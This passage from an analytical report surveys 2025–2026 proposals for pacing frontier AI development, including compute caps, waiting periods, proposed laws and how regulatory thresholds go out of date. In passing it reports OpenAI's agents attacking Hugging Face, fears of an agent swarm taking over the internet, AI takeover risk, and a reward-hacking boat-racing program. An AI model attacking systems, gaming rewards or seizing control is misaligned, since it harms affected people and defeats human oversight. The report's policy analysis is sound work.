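- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval, and inspectors check that the developer uses only approved methods.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
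- Research that leads towards superintelligence, or that makes the agreement harder to verify, is illegal.

People could keep using existing models during the halt. It might last for decades, until researchers had a years-long record of success with alignment problems and governments had dealt with misuse.

A limit on the size of training runs weakens as labs learn to train equally good models with less computation, and the ban on research is meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. R1 used four times as much computation as their limit allows, so at that rate a lab could train an equally good model within the limit about 15 months later.

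Better algorithms would also defeat the limit on unmonitored chips. If each H100 sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for four years, reaching the same ability would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which those chips could perform in 18 days. The team worries even more about sudden advances, which give less warning than a steady trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required computation 7.2-fold by itself.

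The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose depends on a new assumption, that governments can find and stop the research it restricts. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want to exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. That distinction would be hard to enforce, because a better way to train a driving system might also work for a general model.

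The team acknowledges other weaknesses. The agreement would give up some of AI's benefits and America's lead, its inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the powers it gives them. As of 2025 there was no political will to adopt it. It also relies on AI progress needing a lot of training computation, and the team saw OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that this might change.

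Scher and colleagues' draft agreement may have gone out of date sooner than they hoped. It restricts training but leaves people mostly free to run existing models. They think this works only if the halt comes before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research. In November 2026, METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. If they have, the agreement would also have to control how people run models, which Scher and colleagues say would need more invasive measures.

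### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the world would have the option later, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. They thought that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone.

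These signatories worried about how much of the research AI was doing rather than how large a model was. That concern fits the way developers now make progress much better than the 2023 letter does. But they proposed no number, date or trigger, and they assumed somebody could build the tools before anyone needed them.

A week later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested four ways for the United States to slow its own companies:

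- **A temporary pause.** Companies could, for example, have to use all their chips to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
- **Fixed shares.** At least 70% of a company's computing power would go to serving customers and 25% to safety work, which leaves 5% for everything else.
- **Older models for research.** A company could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training it perhaps nine months earlier.
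- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the law might allow less than a 1% existential risk per month.

They consider the limit on risk the best option in principle but the hardest to carry out, because risk estimates are subjective and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. Their example limit of 1% a month is also less strict than it sounds, since it comes to about 11% over a year.

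The option of fixed shares avoids a problem that later plans ran into. An auditor will often be unsure whether a project is safety research or capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable. Under this option the auditor wouldn't have to decide, because the company would publish nearly all the code and results of its safety work, and any commercial breakthrough hidden there would go straight to its competitors.

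### Amodei's two essays

By 12 September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

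Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also asked the US government for a waiver, because competitors who agree on a pace may break antitrust law. Constantin points out that the EU already requires much of what Amodei described, such as adversarial testing and incident reports. EU law does not limit the pace of research.

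Altman and Musk responded favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow.

Amodei partly answers that objection in his second essay, of 30 November, by calling for a law. Under his outline, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a frontier model's training or internal use as well as its release. Anthropic's leaked draft bill had required the government to persuade a judge first.

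The outline also includes what Amodei calls a speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data, but no model can yet build its successor without people. Amodei wants to draw a principled line between the two.

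A waiting period works only if a regulator can recognise a significantly more capable model and can tell when a company uses it for capabilities research. Developers now improve their models in many small steps. If no single step counts as significant, the waiting period might never start.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each generation of models as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Even if AI took six more generations to reach the levels he fears, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days.

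Amodei suggested in September that a government could slow frontier development more generally by either limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a certain ability without matching gains in safety and security. He now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's difficulty in defining and measuring its own AI research threshold counts against that choice. Lifland prefers limits on computing power, and expects any decision to block a model to involve disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is still immature.

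Hours after the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that they proposed no waiting period or enforcement.

### Counting what a company uses its chips for

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the four options of August, published a more detailed plan in mid-November. It limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how to measure that share:

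1. **Log every job.** The company records how long each job ran, on which chips, who started it, and which model or data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the record points back to that agent. For customers' requests, the company also notes whether the answers later went into training.
2. **Classify the jobs.** The company converts the work of its different chips into one unit and estimates how much computing power sat idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capabilities research from everything else. Work that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capabilities research.
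3. **Publish the result.** The company might do this every two weeks. It would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. **Have it checked.** An outside auditor verifies the figures.

Once outsiders can trust the figures, a company or a government can change the shares. The plan includes an invented example:

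| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests that later feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The example still leaves 20% for improving capabilities. In their blog post on the plan, Larsen and Dean consider a stricter cap of 15% starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI improves itself very quickly.

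This design fixes much of what was wrong with a limit on the size of training runs. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the small experiments that lead to better algorithms all use computing power, so they count towards the cap however the company divides the work between runs. It also lets the company earn money with the chips it can't use for research.

The plan depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers can tell capabilities research from other work. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. An experiment on why a model disobeys instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains through work that isn't classed as capabilities research, but checking this also requires judging which work improves capabilities.

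They also say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They worry most about mislabelled research and research on chips outside the company's records. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%.

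Capping the share of computing power used for capabilities research also lets the amount grow with the company's total. Going from 66% to 15% cuts the computing power for this research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total then grew fourfold a year, as the computation in the largest training runs used to, capabilities research would have its original amount back in about 13 months. Better algorithms would also make each hour of research more productive. Larsen and Dean therefore want governments to use the extra year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement, and call the cap alone "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover.

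The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of several measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |
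| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

Postponing a pretraining run does so little because the company continues its research in the meantime. All the figures come from the group that proposed the cap, and they don't all measure the delay to the same event. The estimate for the 60 to 90-day wait also assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Even so, only a very large error would reverse the order of the two-day and one-year estimates.

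### Bans and caps in proposed laws

Some American politicians would ban certain kinds of AI outright instead of setting a measurable limit. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill in September to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A ban on superintelligence has the same difficulty as the threshold "more powerful than GPT-4". Unless the law names something that inspectors can measure during development, they can't tell that a company has broken it until the model exists.

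California's November review recommended giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The Governor describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. A cap that used that definition would come too late, because it would not apply to a company that let AI do 99% of the work but kept a few engineers involved.

A bill introduced on 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session, avoids this problem by counting shares of computing power. State Senator Josh Becker wrote the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists its main parts:

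- Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them.
- The state would cap the share that goes to recursive self-improvement.
- Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.
- The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and adjust them.

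KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the legislative package introduced that day as including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

Becker's bill combines the AI Futures Project's cap with Amodei's waiting period, although Lifland and colleagues had recommended choosing between a rule on shares and a rule on which models may do research. The quarterly review is the bill's best feature, because if a limit stopped working, officials could tighten it without a new law. But to notice that it had stopped working, the Office of Emergency Services would need people who understand AI research.

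The bill also has the classification problem, possibly in a harder form. Larsen and Dean would count all capabilities research, whoever does it. A cap on self-improvement alone would require evaluators to decide how much of a project the AI did. If a human researcher has an idea, an AI agent writes the code and another agent runs 500 experiments, it isn't obvious whether the computing power counts toward the cap.

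Becker says the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he has not named them. No one has settled what the independent evaluation would cost.

### Competition with China

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would not slow down too. Amodei raises it against a full pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The year's delay from a 15% cap would therefore use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace.

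Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in American research would also slow Chinese companies, which copy American models through distillation and may steal American algorithms. The distillation accusations of 2026 make this plausible, although nobody knows how much of Chinese progress depends on distillation. The effect would also weaken as Chinese companies caught up, because they would have less left to copy.

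Amodei would rather extend the United States' lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrict China's access to chips and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That lead would allow a delay of a few weeks or months. But in September Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research, which is more than the lead he describes. To get that much time, the United States would have to slow China considerably through export controls or reach an agreement with it.

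Lifland expects safety to require many years of slowdown, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. But China might use the talks to catch up, and Chinese officials could not easily check whether American labs had really stopped.

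MIRI's draft would let the United States and China each verify the other's compliance independently, with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. The two governments are far from such an arrangement. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

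## Which design features lasted

Becker's bill would let officials adjust its limits every three months as AI changes. Other proposals were meant to last longer by covering companies instead of models, by testing abilities directly, or by imposing duties that don't depend on how developers build AI. These features have a short and mixed record so far.

### Why rules go out of date

A speed limit uses speed as a measurable proxy for safe driving. Some people drive safely at 60 miles an hour and others dangerously at 50, but a limit of 55 is much easier to follow and enforce than a law that just told people to drive safely, because drivers and police would argue over every case.

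*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, examines how proxies in technology laws stop working. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The program learned to circle in one spot collecting bonuses and never finished the race. A law can similarly cover things its drafters didn't care about (overinclusion), miss things they did care about (underinclusion), or do both.

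The article's closest parallel to a training-compute threshold is the American export control on supercomputers. The government wanted to stop hostile countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform each second, in millions (MTOPS). Foreign manufacturers soon sold machines just as fast, so the control cost American exporters sales while protecting less and less. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times:

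| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The limit rose more than 400-fold in nine years, but by the end no limit would have worked, because since the late 1990s anyone had been able to link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still kept the MTOPS measure until 2006.

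A rule that sets a numerical threshold can go out of date in two ways. The number can become too low or too high, which officials can correct, or the quantity being measured can stop tracking the danger. Training-compute thresholds have both problems, because large training runs become common while longer reasoning and distillation weaken the connection between training compute and ability.

One remedy is to avoid proxies altogether. The Sherman Act, the basis of American antitrust law, bans contracts "in restraint of trade" without listing them. S.B. 1047 would have similarly banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Such a rule lasts, but a company can't be sure what it means until a court decides.

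### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, made the fullest case for entity-based rules, which apply based on a feature of the company. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI models in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one, though they offer the figure only as an illustration.

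One argument about compute thresholds is that training compute will get harder to define. Suppose a model above the threshold helps its developer find a better network design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether the new model counts as above the threshold because the older one helped design it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. If several states have compute thresholds, each could decide differently.

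They also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Or it might own a very capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weak model that does, and the two could be harmful together.

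Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise the whole bank because its products can suddenly become risky when the bank does something elsewhere. They can approve each drug separately because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

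Regulating companies rather than individual models also avoids having to define when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models, and report major decisions in between, whether it called them releases, updates or new training methods. Legislators would rarely need to change the trigger, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups and let a small agency concentrate on a few companies.

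Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations supports this argument. A company of its size would surely still have met a $1 billion spending test.

A company could try to avoid the spending test by dividing its spending among affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few leading developers an attempt would be obvious. California's revenue test addresses this by counting a developer's revenue and that of its affiliates together towards the $500 million threshold, according to the California Department of Technology.

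Capable small firms are a harder problem. If a company behind the frontier can build a model that helps make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders won't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate entity-based rule if there are few enough such firms to manage, and heavy investment in defences if there are too many. They treated capable small firms as a future possibility, but by autumn 2026 open models a few months behind the best could already write working exploits.

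In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the group Newsom had convened, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They thought the special risks came from the models themselves and "not their creators (who vary considerably)". This is a good reason to keep some way of covering a dangerous model from an unexpected developer, but a weaker reason to exempt a leading company's models when they are efficient enough to fall below a compute threshold.

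It also matters which feature of a company a rule measures. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell would fall below California's $500 million revenue threshold. A spending test would cover it, but a regulator would then have to decide which spending counts. Both tests also depend on leading models staying expensive to build. If AI makes research much cheaper, a company that spends less than $1 billion may be able to build one.

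Nobody has yet tried a purely entity-based trigger for frontier AI. The revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois apply only to companies with a model above the compute threshold.

### Covering models by what they can do

A capability-based trigger covers any model that can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. It is more accurate than a count of training operations because it accounts for improvements whether they come from pretraining, longer reasoning or training on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their frameworks, while regulators have mostly used compute, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* asks Congress to have CAISI write a capability-based definition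 and keep it up to date.

The main drawback of basing rules on a model's capabilities, rather than its training compute, is that companies have less certainty in advance. A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the introductory text of the EU's AI Act relies on this. But the company can't know what the model will be able to do until the model is at least partly trained.

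Some duties can be triggered by a test after training begins, because the company can still add safeguards before release. But a licence to train, as proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), needs a trigger that officials can check before training starts, and so does a duty to secure the weights from the first day.

California's legislators gave certainty a lot of weight. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it is covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department must also consider other governments' thresholds and the views of interested groups. The list does not include how closely a definition tracks danger, although the definitions are meant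 to reflect technological developments. A department that followed the list closely would probably keep a threshold based on the number of computing operations.

Compute is harder to check in practice than in theory. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to verify the figures companies reported.

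Capability triggers also discourage developers from testing for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about these dangers. A law can reduce the problem by requiring the tests, but it then needs another trigger to determine who must run them.

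The EU combines the two approaches. Developers above its compute line can argue that their models are less capable than presumed, but they have the burden of proof, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. The European Commission can also designate models below the line. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, it wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools could be decisive. Large developers therefore get early warning, and officials have some way to correct cases that the compute count misclassifies.

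Capability triggers haven't lasted, despite their accuracy, at least in company policies. Anthropic repeatedly reworded its threshold for AI research, and its quick biology tests stopped being informative once its models passed most of them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this as a general problem in which a measure gets worse once people try to do well on it. Regulators usually respond with a better test, which then fails too. The essay recommends oversight bodies that can notice when their own tests are failing. Unlike a revenue test, which needs only an accountant, a capability-based law would need such a body permanently.

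### Who can change the rule

Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because they expect that any threshold will by default stop serving its purpose. They list three obstacles. Companies want to know the rules in advance, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own powers, and the agency may lack the expertise. Their remedies include scheduled reviews, enough money for experts, and a clause that limits changes to, for example, the most advanced models.

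The final version of S.B. 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold, so the criticism that the bill could be updated only for inflation isn't quite right.

Among the AI laws now in force, the EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest power to update a threshold. The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and Pinsent Masons describes this as a duty to update it when necessary. Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision in 2025. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. Bertuzzi found that it had still not committed to a change by April 2026, and the threshold was the same that August.

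Part of the explanation may be disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Commission was also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of its evaluation unit just before its enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can designate models individually, which makes a new threshold less urgent, but only if 36 people can find the models that the old one misses.

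California's Department of Technology must send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only advise. Suppose it recommends a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and the legislature follows the timetable of S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September and which took effect the next January. The new threshold would apply from January 2028. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers would by then need only a third as much computation to reach the same ability.

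A yearly review at least forces someone to re-examine a policy, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that American agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality.

The American rule on chip exports changed faster. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit under the limits and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek later trained V3 on H800s. On 17 October 2023, a year after the first rule, the department announced a new one that covered both chips. It skipped the usual 30-day wait, so the new rule took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, promised that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would control it "the very next day".

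| | EU compute threshold | California's definitions | US chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | Commission, by delegated act | Legislature, on a department's advice | Commerce Department |
| What prompts a change | Commission decides one is necessary | Yearly report | Department decides, for example after a redesign |
| Record | Unchanged by August 2026 | First report due January 2027 | Rewritten after a year |

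The chip rule probably changed first because the loophole was easy to see. Nvidia sold the redesigned chips openly, and officials knew which way to move the limit. But a developer whose model falls just below a compute threshold doesn't have to announce it, and officials may disagree about whether to cover the model.

The supercomputer export controls went out of date even though officials revised them six times in nine years. Officials could change the threshold quickly, but for years they kept using the wrong measure of performance. A law that lets an agency replace the measure itself would help, although legislators worried about overreach have more reason to object to that broader power.

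*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, rejects the idea that fast-changing technology needs fast lawmaking. It warns that lawmakers who treat change as a threat can do more damage than the change itself. The warning is fair for detailed rules about a technology nobody understands yet. It doesn't help much with a threshold that is already law, because leaving the number alone also changes which models the law covers.

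### Duties that need no forecast

Some duties work whether AI progress comes from bigger training runs or from a method nobody has thought of yet. The main ones are to report incidents, to not retaliate against whistleblowers, and to publish safety plans.

Incident reporting lets officials learn about a new danger without having predicted it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group Governor Newsom convened, lists this as the first advantage. Incident reporting is also relatively cheap for companies, which pay only when something goes wrong. It can cost the government more. Estimates for a federal cyberattack reporting system run to billions of dollars over ten years, though according to the report the benefits are probably larger.

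Companies may also fail to report. Compliance is sometimes low even where reporting is compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines. Aviation has dealt with this partly by making it safer to come forward, with NASA collecting confidential reports of safety problems for the aviation regulator.

The report advised California to define incidents narrowly at first, so that important reports wouldn't get lost among trivial ones, and to widen the definition as evidence came in. California's data breach law grew this way, as legislators amended it several times to cover more kinds of information. S.B. 53 started narrow, and seven months later its definition probably excluded the break-in at Hugging Face. But the yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, not the definition of an incident, which seems to have failed first. In November 2026 the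 Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needed.

Incident reporting requires a little forecasting, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as an incident. It can also become outdated when it applies only to models above a compute threshold. California's reporting duty covers fewer of the important models as its threshold ages.

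A whistleblower can report a danger that no definition mentions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that companies are less likely to mislead the public if their staff know they can safely tell the government. Its account of Boeing shows why outside checks may not be enough. Before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the American regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator's interests felt undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress strengthened whistleblower protections in 2020, after the crashes.

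Whistleblower protection can't replace testing, because employees can only report what they know. Anthropic's staff didn't notice one of the company's four break-ins for about seven months. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general will publish a yearly summary of reports from AI company employees, which should give the first evidence of how much they use the law.

The requirement to publish a safety plan lasts for a less encouraging reason. A company can rewrite its plan whenever the technology changes, so the law rarely needs amending. But the law may also require very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim in 2026 or 2036 and learn almost nothing. The California report says that publication alone doesn't make anyone accountable, but predicts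 that journalists, researchers and officials will put pressure on companies once they can see the plans. They can only do that if the plans are specific enough to criticise.

### The main proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Checkpoint | Updating power | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's certification, 2015 | AI systems for sale | Get certified or face strict liability | Before sale, then after harm | Agency proposes, legislature ratifies | Not adopted |
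| EU rules by use, 2021 | Intended use | Assess and document the system | Before sale | Commission can add uses within set areas | Law, but high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Structured access, 2022 | Developer's judgement | Keep the weights, control users | During use | Developer changes its terms | Still common, but open models follow within months |
| Pause letter, 2023 | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Stop for six months | During training | None | No leading lab paused |
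| Senate licensing outline, 2023 | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models | Hold a licence | Before release and while licensed | Left open | Not adopted, approval revived in the MONITOR Act |
| Anthropic's promise, 2023 | Tested abilities | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | During training and before release | Company rewrites it | Promise to pause dropped in February 2026 |
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Report to the government | During training | Commerce Department defines the models | Revoked January 2025 |
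| EU top tier, 2024 | 10^25 operations or designation | Evaluate, reduce risks, report, secure | Before release and after incidents | Commission can change the line | In force, line unchanged by August |
| S.B. 1047, 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown, audits | Before training and before release | Agency could reset the compute line from 2027 | Vetoed |
| S.B. 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for heavier duties | Publish plans, report incidents | At release and after incidents | Yearly advice to the legislature | In force, with close copies in New York and Illinois |
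| White House review, 2026 | Advanced closed models, chosen by officials | Give early access (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release | Agencies maintain the test | In use, unpublished |
| Becker's bill, 2026 | Leading developers | Cap computing power for self-improvement | Continuous | State adjusts the cap every quarter | Introduced in December |

No proposal that would make a developer stop, or wait for government permission to release a model, has become law. The American measures that took effect mostly require companies to provide information. The EU's top tier requires more, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since August 2026.

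### How strong the pattern is

The evidence fits the idea that company features go out of date more slowly than model features, but no law relies on company features alone. There is less support for the idea that rules last longer when regulators can update them, since the EU did not use its power to update and the supercomputer controls failed despite constant updates. Capability triggers are more accurate, but companies have had to revise them often. Duties to report and publish have lasted best, though companies also had the least reason to oppose them.

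A dozen proposals are too few to show much about which features help a proposal last. Suppose five of the twelve lasted, including three of the four that shared some feature. That feature could look valuable by chance, because four proposals picked at random would include at least three of the lasting ones about 15% of the time. Someone who checked four unrelated features, each shared by four proposals, would find at least one with a record that good by luck nearly half the time.

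The cases also aren't independent. California took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order, and New York and Illinois followed California. If the threshold fails in all three states, that is one repeated mistake, not three separate pieces of evidence. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect yet.

Politics, rather than design, is the main alternative explanation for which proposals lasted, since light rules passed and heavy ones mostly didn't. S.B. 53 may have lasted longer than S.B. 1047 because of its design, or because Newsom signed it. Biden's order let the Commerce Department redefine which models were covered, but that flexibility became useless when a new president revoked the order.

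Comparing parts of the same law avoids some of this problem, because they faced the same governor and lobbyists. Within a year of S.B. 53 taking effect, its compute threshold did not cover most of Anthropic's new models, and its definition of an incident had probably excluded the most serious event of the summer. Its revenue threshold has shown no comparable problem. That is some evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan, but it comes from one law, and the cases so far have been easy because the leading developers earn far more than $500 million. A harder case will come when a company with little revenue trains a leading model.
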